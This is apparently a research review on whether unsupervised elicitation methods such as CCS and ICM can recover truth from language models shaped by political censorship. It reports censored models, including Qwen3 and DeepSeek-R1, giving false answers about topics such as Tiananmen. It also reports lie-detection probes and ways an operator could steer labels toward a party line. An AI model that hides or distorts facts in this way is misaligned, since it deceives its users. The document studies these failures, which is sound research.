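GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model used for reference, scored 94. In the second column, the model continues an ordinary document instead of replying to a user. This also reduced the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that contained a false claim from 36.6 to 16.9 percent. The gains were larger on DeepSeek-R1, one of three much bigger models in the study. On MiniMax-M2.5, another of the three, example answers raised the score from 26.9 to 74.6. No technique removed all the false answers.

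None of the examples or training data concerned the censored topics, so the models could not have learned the missing facts from them. When the researchers pooled ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model gave 26 percent of the relevant facts without help and 73 percent after the honesty training. Post-training had therefore left a large amount of the information in place.

The techniques seem to work mainly by disrupting the censorship. According to the researchers, filling the prompt with unrelated conversations helped nearly as much as filling it with truthful answers. Training on ordinary chatbot replies helped too. Both findings fit the idea that the censorship is a habit tied to the usual chat setting. A model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's output also fits this idea. The researchers left it out of the study because it made false statements much less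 often than R1, possibly because Llama had never been censored.

The techniques did not include CCS or ICM, and most of them depended on a judge at some point. The example answers were the model's own replies to TruthfulQA, but the researchers kept only the correct ones. The honesty training used demonstrations. Having the model continue plain text requires no labels, but the researchers chose the wording by its score on the 10 adjustment questions. The text also described the usual answers as censored, so someone had to know in advance what the model was likely to hide.

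A method for detecting false answers came closest to working without an outside judge. The researchers showed the censored model one of its own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B was right 86.3 percent of the time, averaged over true and false answers, compared with 91.8 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller model scored 83.2 percent, but only 34.4 percent, well below chance, when asked instead to confess to errors in its last answer. These figures leave out answers of mixed quality, which would have been harder to classify.

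They also trained probes on pairs of identical model answers, one given after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes distinguished true from false answers on the censored topics with 71.3 and 82.7 percent accuracy in the two Qwen3 models. This is encouraging for CCS because it suggests that activations still carry a signal for truth on the subjects that post-training distorted. But the probes were trained with labels that specified which direction to find, and the researchers used more labelled data to choose the layer. CCS would have to find the same direction without labels, among other directions such as one for government approval.

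The correct answers came from other companies' models. GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed. This produced more than 1,500 facts. Gemini also graded the test, so the study relied on a judge to establish that the models had been hiding the truth. A Chinese official could object that the honesty score measures agreement with two American companies. This objection is weak for many items, such as whether candles are a symbol of remembrance for Tiananmen, because there is plenty of evidence that doesn't come from chatbots. It is stronger for facts about motives or the fairness of a policy.

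The result also depends on what the developers included in the training data. The questions were in English, and Qwen3 had evidently learned from text that discusses these events openly. Under China's national standard, developers are supposed to filter all their training data, and a company that filtered thoroughly would leave much less knowledge to recover. Asking the same questions in Uyghur might also work less well, because much of the Uyghur web comes from state outlets.

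### Who can use the base model

The third position assumes that someone can run the search on the base model. ICM's successes all came from base models, including the unreleased base of Claude 4 Sonnet, which only Anthropic could use. Outsiders often have access only to the post-trained version, and sometimes they can only chat with it on a website.

ICM can in principle be run on a chat model, but the model's predictions would then reflect whatever post-training added. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports a small experiment on this substitution, which used base, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 to measure the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions. The researchers compared these measurements with the chatbots' scores on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. As model size increased, the agreement improved fastest for base models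 and slowest for chat models, which suggests that training on human preferences weakens the link between coherence and quality. Eight chatbots is a very small sample, and popularity with users is a poor measure of truth. Still, if ordinary preference training has this effect, partisan training would probably weaken the link further on the subjects the party cares about most.

What an outsider can do depends on what the developer releases.

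| What the developer releases | What an outsider can run |
|---|---|
| Base model | ICM as its developers tested it, and CCS |
| Post-trained model only | Both methods, but on a model that the party's raters have already shaped |
| Chat service only | Not CCS, which needs activations, and ICM only if the service gives probabilities for labels or someone estimates them by asking repeatedly |

The second case still leaves some hope, because a chat model behaves somewhat like a base model again when it continues plain text. The gains on DeepSeek-R1 show how much this can recover. But a company that offers only a chat service can add the chat format to every request, and then users cannot leave it out.

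The Qwen3 family includes base models, so the third position can be tested directly. Researchers could run ICM on a Qwen3 base model with true and false claims about Tiananmen, run it again on the chat version, and compare the labels. If the base model's labels were much more accurate, that would show the search can get past censorship added in post-training. If both sets of labels matched the official account, either the corpus was already too one-sided or the official account was more predictable.

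Such a test is possible only because the developer published the models. A developer that serves or fears a party can keep the base model private and offer only the chatbot. It could still run ICM itself, but it would have little reason to publish the labels. A regulator could order the company to give outsiders access, but would be unlikely to do so in a country where that party is the government.

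## Do the methods find truth or political alignment?

A base model trained on an uncensored corpus has learned a lot about both what happened and what each political side claims happened. CCS and ICM are useful against capture only if they pick out what happened. The two theorems about CCS allow either outcome, so only experiments can show whether the methods find truth or opinion when the two differ.

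### Random words and a character called Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2023, on film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and texts to sort by topic. They used three models: the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, the smaller T5, and T5-FLAN, a version of T5 with extra training in following instructions. For each test they trained CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with PCA and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

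In the first experiment, each prompt about a film review ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. When CCS, PCA and k-means were applied to Chinchilla's activations, their accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell to chance, about 50 percent. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so perfectly. A probe trained with correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain the right answer.

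The added word appears in both halves of a contrast pair, so subtracting one half from the other should mostly cancel its effect. Presumably the effect remained because the difference between the activations for "positive" and "negative" depends on whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows them.

No real dataset would contain such a feature, so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly. With T5-FLAN, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times before they saw the same pattern.

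Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs. If she thinks the review is positive, the word "positive" appears twice in one half of the pair, and a probe that detected only this match would get the same score. The prompt's wording also matters because it states that everyone copies Alice, which gives a model that predicts text good reason to predict that the speaker will copy her too.

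The third experiment is the closest to politics. The prompt contained three worked examples in which Alice named the topic of a text. She was right about an album and wrong about two companies. The prompt also described her as an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and ended with a fourth text without her opinion. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The same probes did well on every other topic, so testing them on albums, animals and films would not have revealed the problem.

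The effect was not general, though. PCA and k-means were still highly accurate on companies, and so were the methods on T5-FLAN. On the original T5, the probes seemed mostly to separate companies from everything else, whether or not Alice disliked capitalism. The prompt also ended with "Alice says" and a choice, so a probe that gave her wrong answer was correct about what Alice would say. Likewise, "The ministry says nobody starved" can be a true sentence about a famine that killed thousands. A method that looks for truth in a model has to distinguish whether a claim is true from whether someone would make it.

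Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) polled themselves and estimated a 70 percent probability that the wider family of unsupervised consistency methods is not directly helpful for finding a model's knowledge (*Discussion*).

### A professor who is right half the time

Canavan and colleagues ran the fullest test so far in February 2026. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested more methods than the 2023 experiments did, including the bootstrapped prompting from the follow-up work on ICM. They also trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, hoping it would carry over to harder questions.

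One of their datasets had a correct and an incorrect solution for each school mathematics problem, and the model had to judge whether the first solution shown was "more correct" than the second. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen solution in each pair an extra feature unrelated to its correctness. In the version modelled on Alice, they added a statement to the prompt that the writer was unsure but that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions.

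| Feature given to a randomly chosen solution | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with it | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Unlike those features, it is also evidence about which solution is correct. For example, a model might be 75 percent confident in the first solution, giving odds of 3 to 1, when a professor favours the second. If the model has learned from its corpus that professors are right 90 percent of the time, the odds become 3 × 1 to 1 × 9, and its confidence in the first solution drops to 25 percent. This reasoning is sensible for professors in general, but it fails here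 because this professor was no more reliable than chance.

The two explanations imply much the same risk of capture, because a party that can attach professors' names to its claims gains under either one. The model learned from the corpus to treat professors as reliable, and consistency methods don't check whether the professors in question are.

### Political statements on which party and truth come apart

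The most directly political test used LIAR, a dataset that *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes as 12,836 claims with six grades of truthfulness. The claims and grades come from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. Each claim in the test also had a label for political stance, which was uncorrelated with its truthfulness label. A method that sorted the claims perfectly by stance would therefore do no better than chance at judging their truthfulness.

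Canavan and colleagues showed the model each statement with a prompt to judge one of two claims true or false. The claim was either "The given statement is politically left-wing" or "The given political statement is factually correct". The methods received no other information about which feature to look for.

With the first prompt, every method's answers agreed more with the stance labels than with the accuracy labels, as they should have. With the second, every method still agreed more with stance, except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions. According to the researchers, this includes zero-shot answering and even the probe trained on labelled number comparisons. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), published on the company's research blog, calls this result a "large performance degradation"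 despite a prompt that clearly named the desired concept.

The rule about negation doesn't prevent this. Calling a left-wing statement incorrect instead of correct changes the claim from left-wing to right-wing, so its political stance reverses along with its accuracy.

A simplified model shows how small an advantage stance would need. Write the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair as

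φ⁺ − φ⁻ = a · t · u + b · s · v.

Here t is +1 for an accurate statement and −1 for an inaccurate one, s is +1 for a left-wing statement and −1 for a right-wing one, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The numbers a and b measure how strongly the model represents accuracy and stance. If t and s are uncorrelated and equally often positive and negative, the points have a variance of a² along u and b² along v, and PCA picks the direction with the larger variance. With a = 1 and b = 1.1, the variances are 1 and 1.21. PCA then sorts every statement by stance and is right about accuracy half the time, although the model represents accuracy almost as strongly as stance. A small difference between datasets in the relative sizes of a and b can therefore make a method like this work well on one and fail on the other.

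The result also gives more power to whoever chooses which side of a CCS probe counts as true. If the probe sorts by party, that choice means treating one party as right about everything, and that party's supporters may not notice anything wrong.

### Could something else explain the LIAR result?

The model may have contained little information about whether the statements were true, in which case the methods could not have found the truth. A model with 8 billion parameters could easily recognise left-wing language but lack the facts needed to check a senator's figure for a state's debt.

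In another test, Canavan and colleagues used the methods to label whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. The labels from CCS, PCA and most of the other methods matched toxicity, a general measure of abusiveness, about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness. Even a small model can surely recognise sexual content, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for this result. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, whose labels did follow the question. Since it can follow a prompt about a concept the model understands, its failure on LIAR is more likely to come from missing knowledge. The probes probably also have a problem with salience.

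The model's ignorance would also only partly excuse these failures. A consistency method still returns a label when the model cannot answer a question, and on LIAR those labels tended to follow party. Users without a trusted answer key could not tell that this had happened. Canavan and colleagues warn about silent failures of this kind, though they were writing about AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.

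A second objection is that the accuracy labels came from PolitiFact, whose judgements some parties dispute. PolitiFact's scale measures more than literal accuracy. In one version of the definitions that *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) gives to language models, a "true" statement leaves out nothing important, while a "mostly false" one contains "an element of truth" but ignores critical facts. Deciding which facts are critical takes judgement, and a model asked whether a statement is "factually correct" may reasonably consider only whether it is literally accurate.

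A simple example shows how biased PolitiFact would have to be to produce the result by itself. Suppose it rated 400 statements, 200 from each side, and marked half of each side's statements true, but 40 of the 100 right-wing statements it marked false were really true. A method that always found the truth would agree with PolitiFact on 360 statements, or 90 percent. It would agree with the rule "right-wing statements are true and left-wing ones are false" on 240, or 60 percent. The two figures become equal, at 75 percent, only when 100 of the 400 labels are wrong and all the errors favour the same party. The threshold is the same for a less accurate method, provided its mistakes are unrelated to party.

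A critic who blames PolitiFact for the whole result has to believe, as some people do, that more than a quarter of its labels are wrong in one party's favour. Milder bias would shrink the gap between accuracy and stance without reversing it. Careless errors by the fact-checkers would pull a method's accuracy score down toward 50 percent, but would not make the method sort statements by party.

The choice of layer is another reason to expect weaker results from the probes. Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary mathematics problems, but the model may represent the truth of political claims more clearly at another layer. Picking that layer would require labels, and for political claims those labels would again come from a judge.

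Finally, the experiment tested bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM, because Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found that the two methods produce similarly accurate labels. But they compared them on standard tasks, where nothing competed strongly with truth or helpfulness. On LIAR, ICM's reward for mutual predictability could make the results worse, since a statement's political side is easy to infer from a list sorted by party. Its consistency rules would do little to prevent this, because most of the statements are logically unrelated. None of the tested methods involved fine-tuning, which produced many of ICM's best results.

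### ICM with a party in the prompt

The closest ICM experiment dealt with opinions. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) wanted models to represent different groups without surveying each group first. They named a group, such as Democrats, Republicans or Independents, and ran ICM on a base model to label whether that group would give each answer to a survey question. They then gave a chat model these labeled answers as examples and tested it on new questions.

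With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the chat model predicted each group's most common answer 81.9 percent of the time when given ICM's examples and 81.0 percent when given examples from the survey itself. ICM's examples were therefore about as useful as real data on the parties' positions. The gain over using no examples was significant for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. This may be because the search depends on one opinion being a good guide to another, and Independents have no party line to follow.

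Mahbub and colleagues also altered ICM's labels at random to make a second set that was equally accurate but less coherent. The chat model did about eight points worse with these examples, which fits the earlier finding that random errors do more harm than ICM's own errors. Models given ICM's labels were also more logically consistent than models given the group's real survey answers. When asked separately about two opposing answers to a question, they more often accepted exactly one.

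The same search produced a Democrat's answers or a Republican's depending on a word in the prompt, and coherence was no basis for preferring either set. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* makes the similar theoretical point that anyone who changes the model used to measure coherence can steer the search toward a goal other than truth.

For Mahbub and colleagues, this flexibility is the goal, and their result doesn't show that ICM would give a party's answers when asked for facts. It does show that a base model contains party lines and that ICM readily finds them once the prompt points to one. In the LIAR test the prompt pointed to accuracy, but it remains unknown whether that would have been enough to steer ICM toward accurate answers.

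Labels can also follow features unrelated to political party. An informal forum post, *How does an LLM explain it’s unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, describes using a language model to explain labels produced without supervision. Whether an answer sounded "nuanced" or "exaggerated" explained much of the labelling. True answers to questions about popular myths often sound more nuanced, so this shortcut works on TruthfulQA, but it would work badly on a government ministry's false statements if they were written in a measured tone.

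### What a fairer test would need

A fairer test would use facts that do not depend on a fact-checker. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds 71,708 pairs of statements from simple facts, such as which party an Indian politician belongs to. Each pair states the fact once correctly and once with a false value, so the labels are known from how the statements were written. A test of political capture would need facts that are just as well documented but that one side would rather deny, along with false claims that each side likes to make. Half of the true statements and half of the false ones should suit the left, and the rest should suit the right.

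They would also have to check that the model knows the facts, for example by first asking about them in neutral wording and dropping any it gets wrong. This would rule out ignorance as an explanation. The check needs an answer key, but only for settled matters of record.

Opinions in the prompt need similar care, because agreeing with someone is often honest. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a professor states a belief and asks the assistant for its own. In 29 percent of the examples that the paper counts as candid, the professor was right and the assistant agreed. A probe that had learned only to detect agreement would get all of these wrong, and the mistake would lower its score.

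Research on lie detection suggests what such a test might find. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined earlier probes meant to detect when a model is lying. On one set of conversations with a character who gives false answers, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many did much worse, and some fell below chance, on another version in which true answers tended to be the less likely text and to go against the model's instructions. A new probe did far better because its training data separated truth from likelihood and from obedience. Building such data requires someone who already knows which answers are true, and that is much harder for questions about a government's conduct than for questions about geography.

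The test should run ICM itself on base models of several sizes, with the layer and direction of each probe fixed before anyone looks at the political answers. If larger models sorted the statements by accuracy, the LIAR result would look like a weakness of one small model. If they still sorted by party, even on facts they had demonstrably learned, the argument that these methods avoid ideological capture would be much weaker. Scale could help or hurt, since larger models have learned more facts, but in the survey simulations by Bang and colleagues, the most advanced model also gave the most partisan answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the LIAR experiment on a larger model or published a reply defending the methods.

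## The decisions people still make in a method without labels

The operator of a consistency method, whether a person or a company, makes at least six decisions even when nobody supplies labels, and someone could try to control any of them.

| Decision | In CCS | In ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Contrast pairs for training the probe | Claims for the search to label |
| Wording | The prompt around each question | The prompt, including the name of the concept |
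| Consistency rules | Fixed: a statement and its negation | Written for each dataset |
| Settings | Layer, random starting point | Weight α, starting labels, stopping point |
| Which side is true | Chosen after training | Left to what the model understands by "True" |
| Validation | A test set and its answer key | A test set and its answer key |

### Choosing the questions

A partisan operator could leave out questions that cast doubt on the party's account, such as those about burial records. The operator could also choose how many of the claims are true, which affects the probes in ways that are hard to predict.

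When Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and PCA on school mathematics, both methods did worse after training only on correct solutions, but not after training only on incorrect ones. Normalization should do as much damage with incorrect solutions as with correct ones, and nobody has explained the difference.

Canavan and colleagues also tested sequences of ten computer commands, some of which ended by running malicious software. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, almost no method scored above 0.75 at telling safe from malicious, where 0.5 is chance. The exception was the probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers instead of these sequences. It scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. If a ministry fills the list with its own accurate statements about rainfall and new bridges, a probe might therefore become worse at detecting the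 ministry's one false statement about a famine.

An outsider can spot missing topics without knowing any of the answers, then add questions about them and rerun the method to see whether the old labels change. Counting the true and false claims on the list is harder because it requires an answer key.

### Wording the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose for TruthfulQA. The plain prompt gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A longer one began with instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless certain. The third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. The researchers copied the instructions from the developers of TruthfulQA to avoid searching for a wording that produced a particular result.

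On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with both longer ones, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less consistent on the other two models, and on T5 most results were close to chance whatever the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that had found truth would not depend on such instructions, and that there is no principled way to choose among the prompts. Their argument may be slightly too strong, since a person told to take questions literally would also answer some of them differently. But the operator's choice of prompt does affect accuracy, and only someone with an answer key can tell which prompt was best.

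Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar effect with probes trained on correct labels. They gave chat models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", either alone or after a question like "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the direction that separated true from false statements with the question was almost perpendicular to the one without it. However, different wordings of the question produced closely aligned directions. An outsider could therefore try several paraphrases of the operator's prompt and be suspicious of labels that appear with only one.

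The outsider needs the exact prompt, because even an invisible character can matter. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, found a stray space at the end of ICM's prompts. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so in ordinary text a separate space mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for ICM prompts without examples, and more for those with randomly labelled examples.

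The operator has the most power when naming the concept. In the author-gender task, ICM labelled which of two blog posts a man had probably written, because the prompt asked for that. A different prompt could have asked which author was older. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* acknowledges that people would still be involved in several parts of post-training. It proposes that they write a constitution, a set of principles for the assistant's behaviour. ICM would then label which of two responses follows each principle more accurately, and those labels would train a reward model. The paper presents human control over the principles as a safeguard against people losing control of AI. But a party that writes the constitution could use it to bias the model without having to corrupt the raters.

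### Preferences the model does not share

There is also evidence that operators cannot use ICM to elicit any preference they want. ICM's developers tested a personal preference for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM, running on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, did no better than guessing.

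Llama can recognise the word "sun", but it doesn't connect the sun with the quality of a poem, so a preference that the operator keeps private can't influence the labels. The operator could instead ask which poem mentions the sun, and ICM would presumably do well, but anyone who read the prompt would see the preference.

The poem test is much less reassuring about a well-known ideology. The model was already trained on the party's newspapers, so a few words in the prompt are enough to elicit the party's line, just as naming an American party was enough to get that party's survey answers. The operator may not even need to mention the party. If most of the corpus presents official claims as accurate, the model may connect "accurate" with "official", even though it never connected "better poem" with "sun". In the LIAR experiment, most methods' labels followed political stance even when the prompt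 specified factual correctness, which gives some reason to worry about this.

### One hundred claims under two prompts

A thought experiment shows how much the choice of name for the concept can affect the result. An operator has 100 claims about a government's farm policy and a base model that knows both the facts and the official doctrine.

| | Doctrine endorses the claim | Doctrine rejects the claim |
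|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 | 15 |
| Inaccurate | 20 | 25 |

The operator runs ICM with the prompt "this claim is accurate". If the search works perfectly, it marks 55 claims true. The operator then changes the prompt to "this claim agrees with official doctrine", and the search marks 60 claims true. Both sets of labels are correct for their prompts, and neither contains a contradiction. They agree on 65 claims and differ on 35, which are exactly the claims where the doctrine is wrong. The search has no way to compare the two sets because each run uses only one prompt. The operator could publish the doctrine labels as a list of true and false claims and still correctly say that no human labelled any of them.

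Anyone who sees the prompt will notice the problem immediately. If the operator hides the prompt, an outsider might check ten uncontroversial claims, which would probably all be among the 65 and pass. Ten claims drawn at random would include at least one of the other 35 about 99 percent of the time, but the outsider would need a trusted source to recognise that claim's label as wrong.

An outsider with access to the same model could run both prompts and compare the resulting labels with the published ones. The published labels would match the doctrine prompt's labels on all 100 claims and the accuracy prompt's labels on only 65. The comparison needs no answer key, but it fails if the model confuses accuracy with doctrine, because then both prompts produce much the same labels.

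A real operator would probably choose a subtler prompt, and could openly borrow the phrase "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" from China's national standard. Some of the 35 labels would then change if the model took "mainstream" to mean the official press. Nobody has measured how many labels would change.

### Writing the consistency rules

CCS has a fixed rule about negation, but ICM's operator writes rules for each dataset. Suppose one rule requires all claims from the same official yearbook to share a label. The yearbook gives the country's area and average rainfall correctly, and the model is confident about both. Because of the rule, ICM also labels the yearbook's invented harvest figure "True".

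Something similar happened by accident with TruthfulQA, where the rule grouped answers by their correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this grouping could help even when the model was unsure of every answer. If a group contained several cities, each proposed as the answer to the same question, the model would be unlikely to predict "True" for all of them. Marking them all "True" would therefore lower the mutual predictability score and push the search toward the correct labels, which were all "False".

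The rules are probably the easiest part for an outsider to inspect, because there are few of them and each should hold whatever the facts are. "Two different answers to one sum cannot both be true" does hold in every case, but the yearbook rule does not. Even so, ICM's developers looked for leaked labels and apparently missed the ones in their own rule.

### Layers, starting points and stopping points

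A CCS operator must choose which layer of the model to read. Poulis and colleagues show that a bad choice can cause serious errors, although their probes used labels. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements like the one about Paris was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but it got nearly every negated statement backwards from layer 4 to layer 10. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe with this flaw could correctly mark "people starved" as true and also mark "people did not starve" as true. An outsider would catch this by testing each claim together with its negation.

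The choice of layer mattered less in the experiments with Alice, the character whose opinion appears in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tried other layers of Chinchilla, and in all of them the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

People can also choose the random starting point for training. When Alice disliked capitalism, almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies, though the probes differed only in where training began. An operator could train 50 probes and publish whichever one suited the party. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of theirs, while the original CCS experiments used only the probe with the lowest loss. Outsiders can at least check whether an operator followed that rule, but a low loss is not evidence that a probe's answers are true.

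The operator could rig the few labels that start ICM's search, but this seems to achieve little. The developers ran ICM on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama, starting from labels that were random, all correct or all wrong. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Starting with only wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search can return to early labels and correct them.

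This is good evidence against simple sabotage. However, the leaky rule for TruthfulQA may have helped the search recover. The wrong labels also weren't chosen to follow a party line, which the model might have recognised and continued. Nobody has tried starting ICM with labels chosen that way.

ICM's operator must also decide when to stop. This matters because label accuracy peaked and then collapsed in the failed replication on Alpaca. A partisan operator could compare the labels with the party line at every step and stop when the two matched most closely.

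Choosing the settings still gives an operator much less control than a judge has. With three prompts, 80 layers, 50 starting points and two directions, an operator can produce 3 × 80 × 50 × 2 = 24,000 answer keys. A judge who labels 100 claims one at a time can produce any of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Suppose the party cares about 10 of the claims, and each run labels those 10 at random. About one run in 1,024, or 23 of the 24,000, would then give the party all 10 labels it wanted. With 20 such claims, only about one run in a million would, so the operator would probably find none. Real runs resemble one another, which narrows the choice further. The wording of the prompt has no such limit, because a long enough prompt could spell out the party's whole position.

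Related research suggests that even a modest choice of settings can be enough to produce misleading results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined studies in which language models label texts and researchers then test hypotheses on the labels. By deliberately choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could make almost any conclusion look statistically significant, even when choosing only among the best models. The result doesn't carry over directly, because a conclusion about a whole dataset is easier to shift than ten particular labels. But the same precaution makes sense here, and the operator should publish the settings before seeing any labels. If the operator hasn't done this, an outsider can rerun the method with many settings and check whether the published labels are typical.

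### Choosing a direction and checking the result

Whoever decides which side of a CCS probe counts as true also picks the claims used to decide. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that copied her would be wrong on that half and right on the other, so its accuracy would be about 50 percent whichever side counted as true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the other topics to decide which side counted as true. An operator could use claims that the ministry had labelled, so an outsider would need to see which claims were used.

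Even on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, ICM's developers used a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided which solutions were correct by comparing their intermediate steps with the dataset's own solutions. This is harmless in arithmetic, where anyone can repeat the check. On political claims, partisan operators could choose the answer key, or report accuracy only on subjects their party doesn't care about. Canavan and colleagues warn that validating these methods only on standard benchmarks such as GSM8K would probably give overoptimistic results. An outsider can ask for a separate score on the contested claims, but someone still has to supply the answer key for them.

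*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also says that people must check whether the model interprets a constitution as they intended. It suggests using scalable oversight techniques, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. The person who makes this check acts as a judge, and a party could appoint them. If the principle is "be fair to the government", that person could approve a model that treats every criticism as unfair. An outsider could test for this by giving the model criticisms that official records support and seeing whether it calls them unfair.

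## Political and moral questions that have no agreed answer

Whether people starved in a famine is a question of fact, even if a government denies it. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the government should have taken grain from farmers to feed its cities, because that is a question about values. Much political argument is about values. CCS and ICM will still sort value claims into "true" and "false", so it matters what those labels could mean.

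### What consistency can do for a value claim

Philosophers disagree about whether value claims can be true. Moral realists think some are, and that "slavery is wrong" would stay true even if everyone came to approve of slavery. On this view, a contradiction among moral claims means at least one is false, but many can be false without any contradiction, as with claims about history.

Expressivists hold that a moral claim expresses a commitment instead of describing anything. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that moral statements express feelings and are therefore neither true nor false. This view makes it hard to explain why contradicting oneself about morality is a fault. Allan Gibbard, a later expressivist, answered by comparing moral judgements to plans. Someone who plans to spend the same evening in Paris and in Rome cannot carry out both plans, even though they haven't misdescribed anything.

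If lower taxes bring in less money, no government can meet all three of these demands: taxes should fall, spending should stay the same, and borrowing should not rise. There are eight ways to accept or reject the demands, and consistency rules out only accepting all three. It doesn't determine which of the other seven to choose. This holds whether one of the seven is correct, as a realist may think, or choosing among them means taking on a commitment, as an expressivist thinks.

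Consistency can still be somewhat useful. Someone who defends emergency powers under their own party and condemns them under the other owes an explanation, and tests with paired prompts check chatbots for this kind of double standard. Consistency can also reveal a hidden factual claim. A politician who accepts all three demands may believe that lower taxes bring in more money, which can be tested against evidence.

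Realists and expressivists differ over CCS's assumption that exactly one half of each contrast pair is true. A realist can accept this for "the tax is unjust" and its negation even when nobody knows which is right. For an expressivist, a person with no commitment on the matter need not accept either half, so there may be nothing for the probe to find.

### ICM on everyday morality

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether ICM could draw moral judgements out of four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled two collections of human judgements. Norm Bank has about 1.7 million crowdsourced verdicts on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ETHICS has more than 130,000 short scenarios, grouped by moral framework.

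On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the human verdicts at least 81 percent of the time for every model. When the base models answered without examples, the smaller Llama barely beat guessing and the larger one reached about 75 percent. The chat versions of both Llamas scored roughly 8 points higher than the base versions, but still below ICM. Fine-tuning base models on their own ICM labels raised accuracy a little further, and three of the four then slightly outscored models trained on human labels. Those last scores are not fully comparable, because the researchers trained chat models on the human labels and base models on ICM's.

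The gains on ETHICS varied more.

| Task | Model | Base model without examples (%) | ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: was an act clearly wrong? | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 |
| | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Duty and justice: is an excuse or a claim reasonable? | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58 | 80 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | under 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism: which situation is more pleasant? | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 60 |
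| | Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 82 |
| | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with particular people. Norm Bank was released as a description of what its participants thought, without a claim that they were right. The ETHICS scenarios came largely from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ambiguous cases were removed, and some items were kept only if four out of five raters agreed. A model that matches 96 percent of these verdicts has learned a widely shared morality very well. But a question such as whether the state should restrict abortion would probably have been excluded, so the high scores come from moral questions on which people mostly agree, where a judge is least needed.

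The third dataset tested for social bias. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, including nationalities, religions and political camps, to make 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a group's right. Base models made errors in 11.97 percent of cases, chat models in 9.85 percent and ICM in 4.1 percent. In their abstract, Alizadeh and colleagues report that ICM helped most on race, socioeconomic status and politics, but in their results they list race, socioeconomic status, appearance and continent of origin. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

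This result calls for caution because some of the "errors" may be accurate descriptions. The dataset includes the claim that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own, and a model may mark it false based on what the North Korean government allows. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said what rights people *should* have.

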